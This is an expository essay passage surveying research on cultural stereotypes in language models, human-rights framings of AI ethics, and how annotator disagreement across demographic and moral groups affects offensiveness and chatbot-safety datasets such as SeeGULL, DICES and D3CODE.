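In each region compared, at least 10% of the stereotypes were known only outside the region. A stereotype counted as known when two of three annotators recognised it, so one person's opinion could decide whether it counted. The comparison also shows what emigrants and their descendants hear about themselves, which may differ from what other North Americans believe.

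To show that wider coverage matters, Jha and her co-authors gave models pairs of sentences such as "A seductive person bought a coat" and "An Italian person bought a coat", and asked whether the first implied the second. The first never implies the second, but ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, predicted that it did in 21.5% of the pairs built from SeeGULL, compared with about 10% for two older stereotype lists and 3.5% for random associations. For Latin American identities, the error rate was 32.6% with SeeGULL and less than 2% with the older lists.

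Countries are a crude proxy for cultures, and SeeGULL's choice of annotators adds to the problem. Its 89 annotators came from only 16 countries, so for most of the 178 nationalities, the "in-region" judges must have come from other countries in the region. A Kenyan may know little about how Cameroonians see themselves. SeeGULL acknowledges that people can identify with several places, and that nationality overlaps with religion and race. Its offensiveness ratings have a similar weakness because all of them were collected in North America.

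*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) matched annotators to countries more closely than its English predecessor. It collected 25,861 stereotypes in 20 languages, with annotators in 23 countries. Only 949 of its 9,251 stereotypes about nationalities also appeared in the English version, so translating the English list would have missed most of them.

Annotators in Portugal and Brazil recognised different stereotypes when they judged the same 1,138 Portuguese pairs. At least two of three annotators recognised 45.4% of the pairs in Portugal and 74.6% in Brazil. Some of that gap could come from stricter annotators in Portugal, but it suggests that country, though a crude category, captures differences that language alone does not.

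Bhutani and her colleagues also turned the dataset into 4,600 multiple-choice questions. For one question, in Bengali, the model chooses which of four people is "orderly", and the stereotyped answer is a Japanese person. The model may also reply that it is unsure.

| Model | Stereotyped answers, original language | Stereotyped answers, English translation |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 61.3% | 58.9% |
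| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.0% | 15.3% |

Testing only in English would have understated the problem for three of these four models, all since superseded. However, a model picking at random among the four people would give the stereotyped answer 25% of the time, so Mixtral's result is weak evidence of stereotyping. PaLM 2 scored too far above chance to have been guessing, but it had also proposed the candidate stereotypes, so the test may have matched its own associations unusually well.

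### Universal rights and local values

Stereotype tests can show what a model has learned, but not how it should behave. In 2022, Prabhakaran addressed that question in two position papers, one about a universal standard and the other about cultural difference.

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that any attempt to make a model fair gives it somebody's values. Because most of the research happens in the West, those values are usually Western, and researchers seldom state them. They propose human rights as an explicit alternative, with the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their main example. They look for what philosophers call an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people can accept for different moral reasons, and cite support for human rights in African, Islamic,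 Confucian and Western thought. Rights assign duties to companies as well as states, and they give engineers and campaigners a common vocabulary.

*Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) describes what goes wrong when a system built in one culture operates in another. The system may work less well, for example by failing to recognise a woomera, an Australian spear-thrower, in a photograph. It may impose its developers' categories on people who don't use them. Safety filters may miss local insults. A chatbot may violate a community's values by mixing sacred words with profane ones. A system may also erase much of a culture by reducing it to a single image, as when an image generator represents Islam with a mosque.

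Cultural relativists object to any universal standard because one society may consider lawful what another considers a rights violation. The human rights paper responds with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", in which the Declaration sets a minimum that protects people against threats common to modern states, and communities can add their own values. Other critics call human rights a form of neo-imperialism. The authors concede that Western governments have used rights language for political ends, but point out that anti-colonial movements used it too, and that representatives of China, Chile, Lebanon and India helped draft the Declaration.

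These replies work well against the charge that human rights belong only to the West, but they help less when a right conflicts with a local value. A chatbot that mixes sacred and profane words may offend a religious community, yet a rule against such text could restrict freedom of expression, which the Declaration protects. People who accept both principles can still disagree about which should prevail. Prabhakaran and his coauthors also accept that rights may not fully express questions of distributive justice, such as how to allocate university places under India's quotas. They regard respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

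### Measuring cultural intelligence

The goal of the cultural incongruencies paper was not a perfectly culturally competent system, because culture keeps changing and may be hard to encode. The March 2026 framework that Prabhakaran and Dev led is nevertheless meant to measure "cultural intelligence", which it divides into three abilities.

A model must first recognise when culture matters, as it does for a question about how people celebrate Holi but not for one about the boiling point of water. The model must then work out which culture is relevant from clues such as place names or dialect, and say when those clues aren't enough. If asked whether chips are served hot or cold, it should explain that the answer differs between Britain and the United States. Finally, its answer must be accurate, fairly represent variety within the culture, and show appropriate manners. An account of breakfast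 in India, for instance, should distinguish northern parathas from southern idli and dosa.

Researchers can check some of this against reference sources, but they need human raters to judge whether an answer is polite or sounds natural. Dev and her co-authors advise against combining the results into a single score, since a product for one country needs different strengths from a global one. They also warn that users may mistake a high score for a guarantee of safety. The paper provides a plan and example questions but does not yet score any models.

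The objection about countries applies here too. The team developed its list of cultural topics mainly with "geo-cultures" in mind, though it expects the list to work for religious or linguistic groups as well. Some of its examples assign one rule to a whole nation, such as that leaving food on a plate is polite in China but may be rude in Japan. Others are much more specific, such as a question about Christian weddings in Kerala. The framework can represent differences within a country, but only where someone has collected the relevant knowledge. Its proposed sources include Wikidata and language models, which have gaps for under-represented cultures, so the team also wants to work directly with communities.

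Knowing more about a culture's norms does not settle whether a model should follow them. Dev and her colleagues recognise that people within a community often contest its dominant norms, and that a test that rewards conformity could reinforce oppression. They want the norms written down so that model builders can follow the desirable ones and override the harmful ones. Writing them down makes the choice visible, but a technology company still decides which norms are harmful, and Prabhakaran's earlier papers had criticised that kind of imposed judgment.

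## Keeping annotators' disagreements in the data

Suppose five people label four comments as offensive or not. Dee and Eli belong to a religious minority and recognise a coded insult against it. Ann, Bo and Cy have never heard the phrase.

| Comment | Ann, Bo and Cy | Dee and Eli | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the coded insult | Not offensive | Offensive | Not offensive |
| Uses it again in another sentence | Not offensive | Offensive | Not offensive |
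| Threatens another user | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| Discusses the weather | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |

Dee and Eli always agree with each other, but a classifier trained on the last column learns to label the insult harmless. Dee's kappa with the majority label is 0.2, while Ann's is 1.

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz made the same calculation for every annotator in three real datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. For sentiment, about a third of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement. The kappas probably overstate agreement, because each text had only three or four labels on average and an annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label.

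Careless annotators would also disagree with the majority, so the researchers checked whether some groups disagreed with it more than others. Only the sentiment dataset included demographic information about annotators. White annotators' agreement with the majority had an average kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

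The researchers asked dataset publishers to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously; to include annotators' demographic details where they can do so responsibly; and to document how they recruited annotators and assigned work to them. Documentation standards have since adopted some of this. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), for example, includes a field for annotators' demographics.

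In a 2023 episode of the TWIML AI podcast, *Understanding AI's Impact on Social Disparities with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, Prabhakaran also discussed how to bring fairness into work with annotators. The resources listed on the episode page include the 2021 paper and a second paper on how a model can use the extra labels.

### One output for each annotator

In that second paper, *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each annotator's label. The model uses BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to turn a text into a list of 768 numbers. A separate output layer for each annotator then predicts that person's label from the same numbers. If an application needs a single answer, it can take a majority vote of the predictions.

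Most annotators label only some of the texts, so the training loss (the total penalty for wrong predictions) counts only the labels that exist. The paper describes this sum in words. With the standard penalty for a classifier, it is:

$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in A_i} -\log p_{ij}(y_{ij})$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled text $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the label annotator $j$ gave it, and $p_{ij}(y_{ij})$ is the probability the model gave that label. If the model gives Ann's label a probability of 0.9 and Dee's 0.5, the text adds 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80 to the loss. If Bo never labelled the text, his output layer adds nothing to the loss, but it still benefits because Ann's and Dee's labels improve the shared representation.

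The researchers tested the model on seven yes-or-no tasks. One was to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 people, and the other six were each to detect one emotion in Reddit comments, labelled by 82 people. They compared the model with the usual approach, which takes the majority vote before training. The table gives F-scores, out of 100, for predicting the majority label.

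| Task | Usual model | Multi-annotator model | Usual model, 53 busiest annotators | Multi-annotator model, 53 busiest annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 57.3 | 59.5 | – | – |
| Anger | 40.4 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| Disgust | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Fear | 59.0 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Joy | 47.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Sadness | 49.2 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Surprise | 41.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 |

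The multi-annotator model was clearly better only on hate speech. It scored lower on four of the six emotions at first, partly because some annotators had labelled too few comments to train their output layers well. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, it scored higher on four of the six, but the two models' scores still overlapped across repeated runs. The extra output layers lengthened training on the hate speech data only slightly, from 20.5 to 22.3 minutes.

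The stronger argument for the model is that it can show when people are likely to disagree. The researchers measured its uncertainty by the variance of its predictions:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{n_{\text{yes}} \times n_{\text{no}}}{(n_{\text{yes}} + n_{\text{no}})^2}$$

The variance of the model's 18 outputs is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split nine to nine. On nearly every task, this variance matched the annotators' disagreements better than two standard measures of uncertainty did. On hate speech, it averaged 0.170 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when the model got it right.

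A moderation system could therefore send high-variance posts to a human reviewer. For example, every annotator labelled the Gab post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" as hateful, but only 44% of the model's outputs classified it that way. The model's majority prediction was wrong, but the variance was close to the maximum, so the system would have flagged the post for review.

Giving each annotator a separate output takes a lot of computation when a dataset has thousands of them. Davani and colleagues suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up this idea of grouping by agreement. Grouping may also help with privacy, since a model that predicts one person's hate speech labels also captures that person's prejudices.

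### Disagreement or noise?

Prabhakaran helped to show that annotators' labels often don't express a stable view, which weakens the case for preserving each person's labels. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) tested how consistently people labelled hate speech over time and across English and German. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than researchers usually assume. Changing the language did not make the labels less stable, although the team had expected it to because psychologists have found that offensive phrases feel weaker in a second language.

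This is a serious problem for the multi-annotator model, which may learn an annotator's passing mood as if it were a perspective. Most datasets record each person's judgment of a text only once, so researchers cannot use them to separate the two.

Some disagreement is noise, but random inconsistency can't easily explain differences between groups. If inconsistency were the only cause, annotators from two countries would agree about as often as two groups drawn at random from the whole pool. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) made that comparison for English-speaking countries, with 100,000 random draws. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups, so some of the disagreement is related to where annotators live.

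### Who finds a chatbot unsafe

To study group differences properly, researchers need many people from each group to judge the same material, but most datasets have three to five annotators per item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), including Prabhakaran, used many more per item to judge chatbot safety in *DICES Dataset*. The annotators judged conversations of up to five turns, gathered during the work on LaMDA, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful.

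DICES has two parts. In the smaller part, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 57 women and 47 men. By race, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The larger part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 judgments from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

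Annotators answered 16 detailed questions in the smaller part and 24 in the larger, on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that annotator. Some cases are far from obvious. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the larger part to test how well language models simulate human answers, includes a conversation in which someone says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

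In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% the experts saw a danger that the majority did not, and in 4% the reverse. The majority was therefore more permissive than the experts, though the experts also wrote the company's guidelines.

Homan, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 annotations of these conversations with Bayesian multilevel models. These models simultaneously estimate how much a judgment depends on the individual annotator, the conversation and the annotator's demographic groups. They also pull estimates for small groups towards the overall average, so that a few unusual people have less influence. The team's earlier preprint, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), compared seven versions of the model. Some treated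 race, gender and age as separate influences, while others let them interact.

Race and gender had strong combined effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, that an analysis of either alone would miss. The degree of harm in a conversation affected judgments in every racial group, but especially among Indigenous and South Asian annotators. Education also had a distinctive effect among Indigenous annotators. DICES's main breakdown has no separate Indigenous category, so there were probably few Indigenous annotators, and the results for them need repeating with more people.

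A multilevel model shows which characteristics predict judgments. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked a simpler question: do members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with everyone else? Their Group Association Index divides the first kind of agreement by the second:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

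Both quantities correct for chance, much as kappa does, but work with any number of annotators. An index of 1 means group membership makes no difference. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles many times and recalculated the index for the resulting random groups.

White men judging the 350 DICES conversations had an agreement score of 0.218 with one another and 0.173 with other annotators. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 1.26, meaning they agreed about a quarter more within the group, largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. For Asian women the index was 0.54, so they agreed with other annotators more than with one another. It would therefore be a mistake to recruit a few Asian women to represent the views of Asian women as a group.

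The index needs to be read alongside the group sizes and agreement scores. There were only nine white men and nine Asian women, and even 0.218 is low agreement. Because the index is a ratio, it can also be large when both numbers in it are small. In a second dataset, people over 50 from China and nearby countries had an index of 2.2, but agreement within the group was just 0.137. Prabhakaran and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement that better annotator training would remove.

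The most ambitious use of the index so far is on generated images. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, including Prabhakaran, Díaz, Davani and Aroyo, built the DIVE dataset from 1,000 pairs, each a prompt and the image a model generated from it. They favoured pairs on which trained safety staff had disagreed. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities, and collected 35,164 judgments of harm.

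Black annotators under 28 were more cohesive than Black annotators as a whole, with an index of 1.39 compared with 1.12. But the differences between groups in how harmful they found the images were modest. When a woman and a man judged the same image, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black and a white annotator the figure was 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups. These figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when annotators judged how harmful others would find the image.

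### Values as well as demographics

With gaps that small, someone's race or gender is a poor guide to their individual judgment. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this by adding demographic information to a multi-annotator model like Davani's, and found no strong evidence that it improved predictions. The fallacy in their title is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They suggest that a model trained on a person's labels may already capture whatever matters, including attitudes and moral values that demographics miss.

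Prabhakaran and his colleagues had begun to measure those values. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English social media comments. Each person rated 40 items, including five inoffensive ones as an attention check, and each comment got at least three ratings from each of eight world regions. Participants then answered a 36-statement questionnaire on six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

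*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) had already used these responses to examine why perceptions of offensiveness differ between regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region around China. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and social status, and when they gave people a definition of offensive language.

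Two moral foundations helped explain the regional gaps: care, the wish to protect others from physical and emotional harm, and purity, the wish to avoid bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. These effects are small, and a survey taken at one time can't prove that the values caused the ratings.

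The same analysis supports Orlikowski's argument. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Measuring values answers part of the objection, because it allows for differences between people from the same country. But when the D3CODE team sorted annotators into six clusters with similar moral profiles, members of the same cluster did not reliably agree about offensiveness. The clusters' Group Association Index ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, compared with 1.00 to 1.36 for the eight regions. The team also did not test whether moral scores help a model predict a new person's labels, which Orlikowski's result calls into question.

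Language may also explain some of the regional gaps. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. Americans are unlikely to have found American comments harder to follow than people elsewhere did. People elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings were guesses.

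### Whose label counts

One comment in the D3CODE dataset complains about transgender athletes and blames feminism. Most annotators in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, India and the region around China did not. A company that hires annotators in only one of these places unknowingly decides whether the comment counts as offensive.

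*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority votes typically default to a Western, white, male perspective. Prabhakaran's own results only partly fit this. The 2021 paper found a gap by race but none by gender. When Davani and colleagues compared Perspective API's toxicity scores with the majority view in each region, the scores matched the views in Latin America and the Arab countries most closely. They suggest this is because many of the crowdworkers who label such data live in the global south. The prevailing view therefore seems to depend on who labels the data.

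A dataset can avoid the problem by reporting each group's view separately, but a moderator still has to remove the comment or leave it up. Davani and colleagues write that no culture's labels are more correct than another's, and that a group's greater sensitivity doesn't by itself mean it should have a different moderation policy.

Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) offer a more practical answer in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*. They first state a policy, then choose how to collect labels to serve it. In their test case, the policy was that missing a real safety problem is worse than raising a false alarm. On an existing set of safety judgments, their method caught more of the problems that minority groups had flagged, without lowering overall precision. In the example of the coded insult, such a policy would let Dee and Eli's objection count even though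 three people outvoted them.

Someone still has to choose the policy that the method applies, and giving more weight to objections isn't always fair. If a group objects to any mention of homosexuality, for example, a rule that acts on every objection would remove gay people's posts about their own lives. The 2023 study of moral values acknowledges that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with equality for marginalised people within that culture, and it points to community involvement and international human rights as safeguards.
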